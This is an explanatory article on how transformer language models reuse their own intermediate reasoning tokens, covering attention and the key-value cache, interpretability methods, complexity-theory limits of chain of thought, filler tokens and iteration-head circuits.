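# How language models read and reuse their own intermediate reasoning tokens

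## How does a language model read what it has already written?

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write their replies by running such a network repeatedly, producing one piece of text per run. On harder questions, the model usually writes reasoning text, including subtotals and partial conclusions, before its final answer. Researchers call this reasoning text a chain of thought. If the model was trained to write it in a fixed format that records the intermediate states of an algorithm, such as long addition, it is usually called a scratchpad.

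*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) summarises a comparison across 20 benchmarks in which chains of thought produced large gains in mathematics and symbolic logic, but helped little or even hurt in other subjects. Unless the model uses tools such as web search, it receives no new information while it writes, so the network itself produces every subtotal in the text. The gains must therefore come from how later runs of the network use the output of earlier ones, which depends on the network's architecture. Nearly all current language models share the same basic architecture, the transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017.

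### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer works on tokens: words, fragments of words, digits or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of, say, 100,000 entries. A table turns each token into a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers. From there on, every position in the text has its own vector, which passes up through a stack of layers. This vector is the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and adds something to it, in two stages that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write out in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*:

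h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

Here hₗ is the residual stream after layer l, Attn is the attention stage and MLP (for "multi-layer perceptron") is the feed-forward stage. Each layer only adds to the stream, so after any layer the stream is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Layer 30 can still use what layer 3 added, unless something in between has cancelled it. After the last layer, a second table converts the vector into one score per vocabulary entry. The program turns the scores into probabilities, then either picks the most likely token or samples one according to those probabilities.

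The feed-forward stage expands the vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number and compresses the result. It processes each position separately, so information moves between positions only through attention.

### Attention

Each layer contains many attention heads working in parallel. At every position a head computes three short vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the current position with the keys of all positions available to it, and then takes a weighted average of their values:

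Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all positions as rows, and d is the length of a key. The product QKᵀ contains one score for each pair of positions, which is high when the query and key point in similar directions. Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a manageable range. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results for that query, so the query's weights add up to 1. If a query's scaled scores for three positions are 3, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the head retrieves mostly the first position's value. A final matrix maps the result back to the size of the residual stream, and the head adds it to the stream.

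At each position, a language model sets the attention scores for all later positions to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) calls this future masking. Each position draws only on itself and earlier ones, so new tokens never change what the network computed at old positions. For example, if a prompt contains "A = 1 + B" before it gives any value for B, the vectors at that equation will never include the value of A, however much the model writes afterwards, and a later position has to compute it.

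### Two channels from an earlier step to a later one

A language model generates text in a loop. At each step, the model M processes the whole text so far, Sₖ, and the program appends the resulting token to it. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) writes this as Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ) and compares it to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds, and who can read a whiteboard and add a single word to it before each reset.

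In practice, the program stores the keys and values of all earlier positions at every layer, because they don't change and recomputing them for each new token would repeat a lot of work. This store, called the key-value cache, grows in proportion to the length of the text. Each new token passes through the layers once, and at each layer the model compares its query with the stored keys.

An earlier step can thus affect a later one in two ways. The model feeds the token it wrote back into the first layer as the input for the next position, and each layer can also read the keys and values that the same layer cached at earlier positions. Suppose a subtotal first appears in layer 20 of 32. At later positions, layers 21 to 32 can read it from the cache, but layers 1 to 20 cannot, because their cached keys and values were computed before the subtotal existed. The subtotal can get back to the first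 layer only if the model writes it as a token, which is also why written steps allow more computation than the layers alone.

Language models get some questions wrong because their late layers can't pass results back to earlier ones. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) cites an experiment by Biran and colleagues on questions that chain two facts, such as the birthplace of a film's director. Sometimes the model identified the director in too late a layer for the remaining layers to find the birthplace. Copying the late representation back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of such failures. In *Write Back the Δ*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) added paths from later layers to earlier ones in otherwise frozen models, with a small trained component to choose among them. Average accuracy on reasoning benchmarks rose by 2.1 to 2.3 points,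 and by 4.7 points on questions that combine several pieces of evidence. The gains are modest and may come partly from the trained component, but they are largest where one would expect a late result to matter most.

The key-value cache can hold far more information per position than the token itself. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000 bits, or about 17, while a single cached value vector of 128 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 2,048 bits. Counting both keys and values, a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer caches 2 × 32 × 32 × 128 = 262,144 numbers per position, or about 4.2 million bits. Many current models store less (in Llama 3, for example, groups of heads share keys and values), and storage size is only an upper limit on useful content. Still, the cache has plenty of room for information that never appears in the text.

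Levy and colleagues would disagree with part of this account. They describe the tokens as the only thing that persists from one run to the next, because the model could rebuild everything in the cache from them. They are right that the cache can be rebuilt, so a program that discarded it after every token would produce the same text, only more slowly. But the cache can hold results that the text determines without stating. For example, the tokens "2 + 3" determine the number 5, but the model still has to do the addition.

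Some evidence suggests that a model uses more from its earlier tokens than the words themselves convey. Pan and colleagues describe experiments in which Pfau and colleagues replaced the reasoning text with rows of dots, and the models still solved their tasks. Those models were small and specially trained, so the result shows that a transformer can work this way but is little evidence of how often large ones do. For ordinary models, *Beyond Speedup* (2026) used cached keys and values to choose between reasoning paths, and found them about as informative for this as the model's full internal vectors, and sometimes more. An outside program can therefore extract this information from the cache, but the model itself may or may not use it.

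"Rereading" can mean two things. Attention heads at a later position may fetch the written digit, or they may fetch something the upper layers worked out at an earlier position, which may not be the digit's position.

### One short sum, token by token

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, gave models small chains of equations to solve. One solution contains the line "B = 2 + 3, B = 5, A = 1 + B, A = 1 + 5, A = 6". For simplicity, we assume that each symbol is one token.

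When the model reads "3", attention heads at that position can retrieve information about "2" and "+" from the cache, and the feed-forward layers could compute 5 immediately. The text doesn't show whether they do. The next tokens are a comma, "B" and "=". At this second "=", the upper layers must represent 5 in some form, because the model outputs that digit next.

When the model writes "5" after "2 + 3 =", a number that had existed only in its activations enters layer 1 at the next position as a digit, through the first channel. The digit's vector there is the same whether it came from 2 + 3 or 9 − 4, and whether the model gave it a probability of 99% or 55%. The second channel still holds the keys and values of "3" and "=", which may also contain 5 in the upper layers.

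The model next writes "A = 1 + B" and then "A = 1 +", where it needs the value of B. An attention head at this last "+" can find the value if its query matches the key at the digit 5. For them to match, the digit's position must contain information linking it to B, which earlier heads can move there from the preceding tokens. The head then copies the 5 from where it was written, through the value vector at that position, and the model writes it. At the last "=", heads retrieve 1 and 5, and the layers add them to get 6.

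The model could have got the same 5 in other ways, and the text would be identical. An attention head in the upper layers could have read the sum from the cached vectors at "=" or "3", which may already hold it. Or heads could have retrieved 2 and 3, and later layers could have recomputed the sum.

### Finding out which route a value took

A large attention weight does not establish that a head is using the token it attends to. Suppose a head at "+" puts 0.84 of its weight on the digit 5. The weight multiplies a value vector, and if that vector is tiny or points in a direction that later layers ignore, the large weight has little effect. The weights must also add up to 1, so a head has to put them somewhere even when no token is relevant. In the upper layers, the position of "5" also holds much information besides the digit, and the head may be using that instead.

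Experiments support these doubts. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews two from 2019. Jain and Wallace found very different attention patterns that left a model's predictions unchanged. Serrano and Smith found that removing the tokens with the highest weights often had little effect, while removing tokens with low weights sometimes did serious damage. Both teams worked mostly on text classifiers far smaller than today's language models, so the degree of mismatch may differ in current models. But a weight still shows only where a head drew from, not whether the result mattered. Researchers have four main tools for testing whether it did.

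A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to read a value from a model's activations. Kudo and colleagues trained one for every combination of token position, layer and variable. The probe computes Wh + b from the residual-stream vector h, which gives a score for each digit, and picks the digit with the highest score. Each probe was trained on 10,000 sums and tested on 2,000 others that shared no arithmetic expressions with them, so it could not succeed by memorising that 2 + 3 goes with 5. A variable's value typically became readable a few tokens before the model wrote it, which fits the idea that the cache holds values before they appear in the text.

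A probe cannot show that the model uses the value it detects. Barez and colleagues point out that activations may contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A powerful probe may also compute the value itself, so Hewitt and Liang proposed training the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting its accuracy. A probe applied near a written 5 may detect only the digit. Low accuracy doesn't show that the value is absent, since it may be present in a form that a linear classifier misses.

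Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses information stored at earlier tokens. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs, for example one containing "B = 2 + 3, B = 5" and one containing "B = 2 + 6, B = 8", and replaces chosen activations in the first run with those from the second. The effect is M(original run) − M(patched run), where M is a measure of the output, such as how strongly the model favours one digit over another. If patching at the written digit leads the first run to continue with "A = 1 + 8", that position carried the value. The text in the patched run still reads "B = 5", so the patch separates the effect of the cached activations from that of the visible text. Repeating the patch at different positions and layers shows where the value travels.

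However, patching results can change when researchers substitute zeros or average activations instead of values from a second run. If a patch has no effect, another route may be carrying the same value. Even a successful patch locates an influence without explaining the whole mechanism. Barez and colleagues estimate that the sets of components researchers isolate typically account for 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour.

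Researchers can test whether a head matters by ablating it, which means replacing its output with zero or with its average over many inputs. Zero is cruder because it can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. Michel and colleagues removed each of the 144 heads of BERT, an early transformer, one at a time and found that most contributed very little. Redundancy partly explains this. When two heads fetch the same value, removing one has almost no effect unless the other is also removed. Later layers can also compensate for a missing head. A large drop in accuracy is therefore more informative than a small one, but it doesn't show exactly what the head supplied.

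A forced prefix requires no access to activations. The experimenter supplies reasoning text in which B is computed as 2 + 3, changes "B = 5" to "B = 7", and has the model continue. If it writes "A = 1 + 7, A = 8", the written digit decided the outcome. If it writes "A = 6", there are several possible explanations. The edit changes the cache only from the 7 onwards, so the model may have used a 5 stored in the upper layers at the earlier "3" and "=" positions, or it may have added 2 and 3 again. It may also have treated the 7 as the kind of error it was trained to correct, in which case the result would be weak evidence about how it handles a chain of thought without errors. Distinguishing the first two explanations requires a patch at "3" and "=" that replaces the stored sum but leaves the operands unchanged.

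## Why do written steps let a fixed number of layers compute more?

In one run of the network, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. An operation that needs the result of another must happen in a later layer, so a network with L layers can perform a chain of only about L dependent operations. A longer prompt doesn't change this, because it adds positions that the network processes in parallel but no layers.

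Writing a token lets a model with L layers perform more dependent operations, because the token goes back in at the bottom and all L layers can build on a result that had only just reached the top. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the result's depth to zero. Each written token allows up to L more dependent operations, so T tokens allow up to T × L. For a 32-layer model that writes 100 tokens, the limit rises from 32 to about 3,200. A real chain of thought probably falls well short of this limit, since many of its tokens depend very little on the ones just before them, and a single token passes on at most about 17 bits of what the upper layers computed.

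The limit matters only for serial problems, in which each step needs the result of the one before. Adding 1,000 numbers modulo 7 (keeping only the remainder after division by 7) takes 999 additions by hand, but it isn't serial, because an attention head can average all the numbers at once and the feed-forward stage can turn the average into the remainder. Now suppose the task is to square a number modulo p, square the result, and so on 1,000 times. Cryptographers conjecture, under certain technical conditions on p, that this would take about 1,000 rounds even with a huge number of parallel processors.

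### The formal results

Theorists make the argument precise by comparing a transformer with a Boolean circuit, a loop-free network of AND, OR and NOT gates. A circuit's size is how many gates it contains, and its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal passes through, one after another, before the circuit gives its answer. Depth measures how long the computation takes when everything that can run in parallel does. Complexity classes group problems by how the resources they need grow with the input length n.

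| Class | What is enough to solve its problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | A circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size, whose AND and OR gates take any number of inputs | Does the list contain a 1? |
| TC⁰ | The same, plus majority gates, which make counting possible | Is the number of 1s even? |
| NC¹ | A polynomial-size circuit of two-input gates, with depth proportional to log n | Where does a list of shuffles leave five objects? |
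| L | Working memory proportional to log n | Where do the arrows lead, if each node has only one? |
| NL | The same memory, for a machine that may guess | Does a path connect two nodes of a directed graph? |
| P | Polynomial time | What does a given circuit output? |

Each class contains the ones above it. Mathematicians have proved that TC⁰ is larger than AC⁰, but not that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰. Nearly all of them believe it is, and many of the results below therefore assume TC⁰ ≠ NC¹.

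William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that a transformer answering in a single pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. They assumed a fixed number of layers, a width that grows at most polynomially with n, and log precision. Log precision means that the bits used for each number inside the network grow in proportion to log n, which is just enough to store a position or a count. More precision doesn't seem to help, since *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the limit to precision far beyond anything practical. *Let Me Think!* (2025) uses a similar limit to argue that one pass cannot, in general, determine whether two nodes of a graph are connected.

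Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, then allowed the transformer to write tokens before answering. If the number of tokens is proportional to log n, the transformer stays within L, so it still can't find paths in directed graphs unless L = NL. If it is proportional to n, the transformer can simulate any machine that has a fixed number of states and reads its input once from left to right. With polynomially many tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. With no limit on tokens, they can simulate any computer program, according to results in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*.

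The proof for P shows how a network can use its own text as memory. The transformer simulates a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes one token recording the new state, the symbols written and the direction of each move. The text never contains the whole tape, so the transformer has to work out which symbol the machine is now reading. One attention head averages the recorded moves to find the current position, and another fetches the most recent token from a step when the machine was at that position. The construction needs some idealised parts, including attention that splits its weight equally among the best-matching positions and a slightly more general normalisation step than real models use, but the upper limits hold without them.

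Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved a similar contrast for two tasks from school mathematics, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. Both tasks are done modulo a prime so that each number is a single token. If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, then for any number of layers and any polynomial limit on width, there is a problem size at which no log-precision transformer gets every answer right in one pass. With written steps, five layers of fixed width are enough for arithmetic at any length, and four are enough for equations. The transformer carries out one operation per line and copies down the rest of the expression. Feng and colleagues also proved that a recurrent network of constant size, which keeps only a fixed-size summary of what it has read, cannot solve either task with the same written steps, presumably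 because it can't go back to the previous line to copy from it.

Li and colleagues showed by construction that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute the output of any circuit with T gates by writing T tokens, one per gate. At each step, attention fetches the two values the gate needs, and the feed-forward stage combines them. They assumed that each number has a fixed number of bits, which is closer to real hardware than log precision. However, their construction stores the circuit's wiring in the vectors that mark each position, so it needs a different network for each input length.

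Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that a transformer with a very short chain stays in the same complexity class as one with no chain. If each token is a 0 or a 1 and the chain has log₂ n tokens, there are only n possible chains, so a shallow circuit can evaluate all of them in parallel and keep the one that the network would have written. This multiplies the circuit's size by about n and adds almost nothing to its depth. A real network is too small to run this search, so a short chain may still help it in practice. But they could not name a concrete problem that a transformer can solve with a chain of logarithmic length but not without a chain.

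### Shuffling five objects

Li and colleagues tested the theory on lists of shuffles of five numbered objects in a row. Each shuffle gives, for every place in the row, the place its new object comes from. If the row is 2 1 3 4 5, the shuffle (2 3 4 5 1) moves the first object to the end and every other object one place to the left, which gives 1 3 4 5 2. The shuffle (1 2 4 3 5) then swaps the third and fourth objects, which gives 1 3 5 4 2. Applying the two shuffles in the opposite order would have given 1 4 3 5 2.

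A model that writes the row after each shuffle needs only a few layers per step. Attention can fetch the last row and the next shuffle (the next section describes the heads that do this), and the model then looks up the resulting row. There are 120 possible rows and 120 possible shuffles, so the lookup table has 14,400 entries however long the list is. A list of 1,000 shuffles takes 1,000 written rows, each computed by the same few layers.

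Without written rows, a shallow network can't work through the list from left to right, but it can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs. Each round halves the list, so 1,000 shuffles become 500, then 250, and after ten rounds only one is left. If each layer did one round perfectly, 32 layers could handle 2³² shuffles, more than four billion. But the number of rounds grows with log n, and if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, no fixed number of layers is enough for every length. This follows from David Barrington's 1986 proof that any problem in NC¹ can be translated into a list of shuffles of five objects, so a fixed-depth solution for the shuffles would give one for every problem in NC¹.

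The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that a large model could handle a list of 20 shuffles in one pass. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how much regrouping networks actually learn. They trained small transformers on random lists drawn from the 60 shuffles that amount to an even number of swaps, a group called A₅. Some of the networks wrote no chain but were trained to predict the correct running result at every position. These networks correctly followed about the first 8 shuffles with two layers, 30 with four, and 110 with eight. That is more than one shuffle per layer, so they had learned some regrouping. But going from four layers to eight increased their reach less than fourfold, while perfect pairing would have increased it 16-fold. The networks that wrote the running result after each shuffle were correct at every length tested, up to 128.

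Chains also give the model extra information in training, because they show it every intermediate result. To control for this, Li and colleagues trained one set of models to write the intermediate rows as a chain, and another to predict the same rows at the input positions, without feeding the predictions back into the first layer. The models without a chain mostly got about 20% of the objects right, about what they would get by guessing a number from 1 to 5, and only those with a chain solved the task well. So feeding the results back made the difference, although Li and colleagues scored each step of the chain with the correct earlier steps supplied.

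The theorems so far show only that a one-pass network must fail on some inputs, so they don't rule out one that gets 99% right. He and colleagues used a result of Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola to rule this out for A₅. On long enough random lists, no shallow circuit does noticeably better than guessing, which is right 1 time in 60. (This must also rest on an unproven assumption, since otherwise it would prove that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹.) When He and colleagues replaced finished chains with filler, random tokens or a template in their experiments, accuracy fell from 100% to between 1.5% and 1.9%, close to the 1.7% expected from guessing.

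### Parity

A model can compute parity, which is whether a list of bits contains an even number of 1s, without written steps, although researchers often use it to illustrate their value. The order of the bits doesn't matter, so a network can count the 1s in one attention step and check whether the count is even. Li and colleagues found that a single layer was enough. Parity looks as serial as the shuffles because one can also solve it by going through the list and flipping a running state at each 1. Written steps may make parity easier to learn, especially on long lists.

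Whether a one-pass transformer can compute parity depends on the assumed numerical precision. If each number has a fixed number of bits, rounding eventually spoils the count, and the transformer can compute only functions in AC⁰, which does not contain parity. If the number of bits grows logarithmically with input length, it can compute parity. Rounding affects real models too. Li and colleagues point out that Llama 2's 16-bit format can't represent 257, but this is a problem with counting and is unrelated to serial steps. Pan and colleagues list parity with graph connectivity among the problems that a constant-depth transformer cannot solve, which is true of parity only at fixed precision.

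A problem can depend on order without being hard for shallow networks. With four objects instead of five, the order of the shuffles still changes the result, but the problem splits into a fixed number of stages, and within each stage order doesn't matter and counting is enough. Mathematicians call such groups of shuffles solvable. Five is the smallest number of objects for which no such split exists.

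### What the theorems leave out

The theorems concern which networks exist, so training can't produce a network they rule out but may still miss one they prove exists, as Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge. He and colleagues found a clear example of such a miss in a task that combines shuffles of four objects with addition modulo 5, which a shallow network can solve at any length. Without a chain, their networks got only 25% right on lists of 128, the score a network would get by working out the part that doesn't depend on order and guessing the rest.

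Networks that wrote the running A₅ result only after every k-th shuffle also failed, with accuracy at chance. Only chains with one result per shuffle solved the task. He and colleagues take this as evidence that a chain helps only if its length grows with the input. But a chain with a result after every second shuffle also grows with the input, and a four-layer network that can follow about 30 shuffles in one pass should handle a few per written result. The theorems don't rule out such chains, so training probably caused the failure.

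Tests on large models measure the limit no better. He and colleagues gave Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters the A₅ problem in words. With its full chain of thought, the largest model got 62% right on lists of four and 29% on lists of eight. With filler instead of the chain, or with no chain at all, every model scored 3% or less, even on lists of four, which a deep network should have enough layers to solve. They did just as badly on groups whose problems shallow networks can solve.

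The theorems on what transformers can do also give little idea of how many tokens a problem needs. Merrill and Sabharwal's upper limit allows a rough estimate. A Turing machine needs roughly (n + t)² steps to simulate a transformer that reads n tokens and writes t, so a problem that takes n⁶ steps needs a chain of at least about n³ tokens. Few sharper bounds exist. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves that, for several tasks, the chain must grow at least in proportion to the input. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) gives the same bound for parity, multiplication and finding a median. Deciding whether one node leads to another in a loop-free directed graph takes at least on the order of E log V tokens, for E edges and V nodes. Known methods come within a logarithmic factor of these bounds.

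These bounds apply to hard attention, in which each head reads a single position. They may be too high for real models, because an ordinary head can take an average and so solve parity with no chain at all. But natural formats are often much longer than the bounds require. If a model evaluates an expression of n tokens by Feng and colleagues' method, each line is about two tokens shorter than the one before, so the whole chain is about n²/4 tokens long.

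### Filler tokens

A written chain of reasoning gives a model extra depth, because each token can build on the one before, and extra positions at which to compute in parallel. Filler tokens, such as a row of dots between the question and the answer, provide only the extra positions. The dots don't depend on anything the model has computed, so the network could process them all in one pass. Even with polynomially many dots, a transformer stays within TC⁰. Filler should therefore help with parallel problems that need more room, but it can't help with a serial problem that needs more sequential steps than the layers can perform.

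*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) tests this with a problem that can be solved in parallel. Given up to 12 short strings of digits, the model has to say whether any three add up to zero in every place, modulo 10. Twelve strings form 220 triples but only 66 pairs. If the model writes filler dots before its answer, each dot can add up one pair, the next layer can check whether a third string completes it, and the answer position can check whether any dot found a match. A four-layer model reached 100% with dots but failed without them, even after five times as many training steps. The models learned to use the dots only when their training data also included written chains that split the problem into independent pieces. Chains in which later steps depend on earlier ones weren't enough. At the time, filler didn't improve the performance of Claude 2 or GPT-3.5 on common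 benchmarks.

Newer models do gain from filler, without any special training for it. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, cite tests by Ryan Greenblatt in which 300 counting tokens ("1 2 3 …") raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions that chain three facts from 18% to 34%. They found gains in two open models as well:

| Task | DeepSeek V3, without → with filler | Kimi K2, without → with filler |
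|---|---|---|
| Add two recalled facts, such as atomic numbers | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Give the last letter of a recalled name, such as a state's capital | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a short system of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Dots, numbers and letters of the alphabet worked about equally well, but scrambled sequences worked less well. Filler before the question didn't help, as expected, since those positions can't draw on a question that comes later. The effect isn't universal. Qwen 3 480B gained a little on the letter task and nothing on addition.

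Brauer and colleagues also passed vectors from intermediate layers over the dots through the model's output table to see which token each one made most likely. On the equations, the intermediate values appeared in the same order from lower to higher layers as when the model answered at once, but they were spread out over the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it. To test whether the intermediate values over the dots affected the answer, they took pairs of questions that differed in one recalled fact and replaced the cached keys and values at 100 dots in one run with those from the other. The other question's answer rose from about 96th place to 11th among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The dots therefore held information that influenced the answer, but usually not enough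 to decide it.

Filler doubled accuracy on the equations even though they are serial, which doesn't contradict the theory because their chains of dependent operations are short. In one example, ab = 51, da = 2ab − 21, and the question asks for 3da − 79, which is 164. Solving it takes four dependent operations, and DeepSeek V3 has dozens of layers. The filler probably helps the model fit a short chain into those layers, for instance by giving it more positions at which a value can be ready in time for the next step. A gain from filler therefore doesn't prove that a problem is parallel. The theory makes a firm prediction only when the chain of dependent operations grows, as it does in He and colleagues' long lists of shuffles, where accuracy was at chance when filler replaced the written steps. Accuracy was also at chance on lists of eight, which a four-layer network can handle in one pass,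 so the result on short lists reflects what those networks had learned to do without written steps.

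## How does an iteration head find the last result and the next input?

To work through a list of shuffles in writing, a model needs the last row and the next shuffle for each new row. Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, trained transformers small enough to trace how attention supplies both. They called the pattern they found an iteration head, although it uses one head in each of two layers. These heads serve almost entirely to find the next item. The model doesn't need to search for the last result, because it has just written that token and is now processing it.

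### One state per token

Cabannes and colleagues studied tasks in which a state s changes once for each item of a list, always by the same rule:

sₜ = F(sₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is item number t, and the state starts at 0. They used three rules. In copying, F ignores the old state and returns the item. In parity, F adds the item to the state modulo 2. In a task they call polynomial iteration, F multiplies the state by the item and adds 1, modulo 11. A network that answers in one pass has to fit all these updates into its layers, so they had their network write down every state.

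Each sequence contains a token naming the task, L items, a marker for the end of the input, L states and a closing token. For the parity of 1, 0, 1, 1 the states are 1, 1, 0, 1, and the sequence looks like this:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | parity | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | end of input | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | close |

### Position subtraction

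Suppose the network has written s₂ at position 7 and must now produce s₃. The residual stream at position 7 starts as the sum of two learned vectors, one for the token 1 and one for the position 7. The circuit then takes four steps:

1. The attention head in layer 1 has a query that matches the key of the end-of-input marker. It copies the marker's position, 5, into the residual stream at position 7.
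2. The feed-forward stage of layer 1 combines the two positions: 7 − 5 + 1 = 3. For a list of L items, the marker is at position L + 1 and the last token at L + t, so the general formula is t = (L + t) − (L + 1) + 1.
3. The head in layer 2 uses this result as its query. The key at position 3 matches, and the head fetches x₃, which is 1.
4. The feed-forward stage of layer 2 now has x₃ from attention and s₂ from the residual stream, which has carried it since the token entered layer 1. It computes F: 1 + 1 = 0 modulo 2.

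The same steps produce every state. For s₁, the last token is the marker itself, which stands in for the starting state 0.

| To write | Last token is at | Subtraction | Item fetched | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 5 (marker) | 5 − 5 + 1 = 1 | x₁ = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| s₂ | 6 | 6 − 5 + 1 = 2 | x₂ = 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| s₃ | 7 | 7 − 5 + 1 = 3 | x₃ = 1 | 1 + 1 = 0 |
| s₄ | 8 | 8 − 5 + 1 = 4 | x₄ = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

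The network needs the marker because the lists differ in length. Position 7 goes with item 3 in a list of four items, item 2 in a list of five, and item 1 in a list of six. If every list had the same length, the network could memorise which item goes with each position. For lists of 1 to 32 items, 528 combinations of marker position and current position map to 32 different items. Because positions are learned vectors and not numbers, "subtraction" describes only the result of this mapping. The network may well use something closer to a lookup table.

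Only step 4 depends on the task. A network that has learned steps 1 to 3 for copying could reuse them unchanged for parity and would need only a new F. F is a small table, with four combinations of state and item for parity and 121 for the polynomial.

### What the trained networks do

Cabannes and colleagues trained networks with two layers, one attention head per layer and vectors of 128 numbers. The training data were lists of 1 to 32 items, and training ran for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data). On a parity list of 29 items, where the marker is at position 30, every position after the marker put nearly all its layer 1 attention on the marker. In layer 2, attention moved along the input by one item for each state written. For a given list length, these patterns barely changed when the items did, which makes sense for heads that select by position rather than content.

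To test whether the network uses what it attends to, they intervened on the attention weights. When they imposed the ideal pattern and set all other weights to zero, accuracy stayed perfect. When they removed either the attention to the marker in layer 1 or the attention to the right item in layer 2, accuracy fell to near random. The network therefore needs both links and no others.

They tested the division of labour by training a network on copying, then retraining only the feed-forward stage of layer 2 on parity. The network reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 20 epochs, which is strong evidence that F sits in that stage and that the state is available there. Copying doesn't use the old state, so the original training didn't train the network to preserve it, but the residual stream carried it there anyway. The division was less clean in other networks, where they found F spread over the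 feed-forward stage, the value and output matrices of the layer 2 head, and the table that turns vectors into tokens.

### Moving the circuit to a new task

Parity took these networks much longer to learn than the polynomial. In a comparison on lists of up to 16 items, averaged over 100 runs, networks trained only on parity needed about 1,000 epochs. Networks that first trained on the polynomial for 200 epochs, long enough to form an iteration head, solved parity after fewer than 30 more.

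Cabannes and colleagues think parity is slow because a network can solve it in many ways, such as counting the 1s or following the list, and these solutions pull the weights in different directions during training. The polynomial leaves fewer options because the order of the items matters. Starting from a state of 1, the items 2 and 3 change the state to 3 and then 10, while 3 and 2 change it to 4 and then 9. The attention patterns of the parity networks varied a lot from run to run, which fits this explanation but doesn't test it directly.

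They suggest that code and mathematics in the training data might similarly help large language models by teaching them circuits they can reuse elsewhere. The experiment supports this only by analogy. Parity and the polynomial had the same layout, marker and range of lengths, so the network could reuse its heads unchanged, but a page of code and a legal argument have much less in common.

### Where networks depart from the circuit

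Position subtraction fails first when the network is small. When the vectors had few dimensions, heads in layer 1 still found the marker, but heads in layer 2 had trouble finding the right item. Lining up hundreds of queries with the right keys is easy in many dimensions, but in few dimensions it takes a special geometric arrangement that training rarely found. Some small networks avoided part of the problem. While reading the input, their layer 1 head copied each item to the position after it, so every position held two neighbouring items. The layer 2 head then attended only to every other position, which halved the number of positions it had to find.

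In a larger network, with three layers and two heads per layer, Cabannes and colleagues could still recognise the circuit, but several heads shared each part of it. They found it because they already knew what to look for, which suggests it would be hard to discover in a model with hundreds of heads.

On parity, a network with a single layer learned to write the correct states, although it has no second layer in which to fetch the next input. The paper doesn't explain how, but the circuit must be very different from an iteration head. On the polynomial task, one layer did clearly worse than two.

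On parity lists of up to 32 bits, networks with vectors of only 32 numbers did better when they answered at once than when they wrote out the states. Adding up 32 bits was apparently easier than subtracting positions to find the next item. Networks with longer vectors showed the opposite pattern. Those that answered at once tended to memorise the training lists, while those that wrote the states learned the rule. Writing the states therefore adds the work of finding the next item, although some layouts avoid the subtraction.

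### The same pattern in larger networks

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, trained GPT-2-sized networks (about 124 million parameters) on tasks with 60 possible states. One task used A₅, the group of 60 shuffles of five objects that He and colleagues also used. The layout was nearly the same as in Cabannes and colleagues' work, with the list, a separator and then one token per state. At every step, some heads moved the next item to the position of the last written state, as the layer 2 head does in the iteration circuit.

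On longer lists, the networks also used a second route, in which heads gathered information about all the items at the separator and later positions read from there. When Zhang and colleagues blocked the direct link from the current position to the next item, the accuracy of a linear probe reading the item at the current position fell from over 90% to almost zero. They conclude that the networks need the direct link to pick the right item out of the mixture at the separator.

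Replacing the output of individual attention heads had little effect on the predicted state, perhaps because several heads carry the same item. The feed-forward stages mattered much more, and the one in the last layer alone accounted for 72% of the increase in the correct state's score. With 60 states and 60 items, F has 3,600 entries, 60 of which lead to each next state. Zhang and colleagues matched 90% of the neurons in that last stage to a next state whose entries activated them. They used a lenient threshold, an overlap of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, where chance gives 0.017, and only about 15% of the neurons matched perfectly. Still, the stage looks much like a lookup table spread over many neurons.

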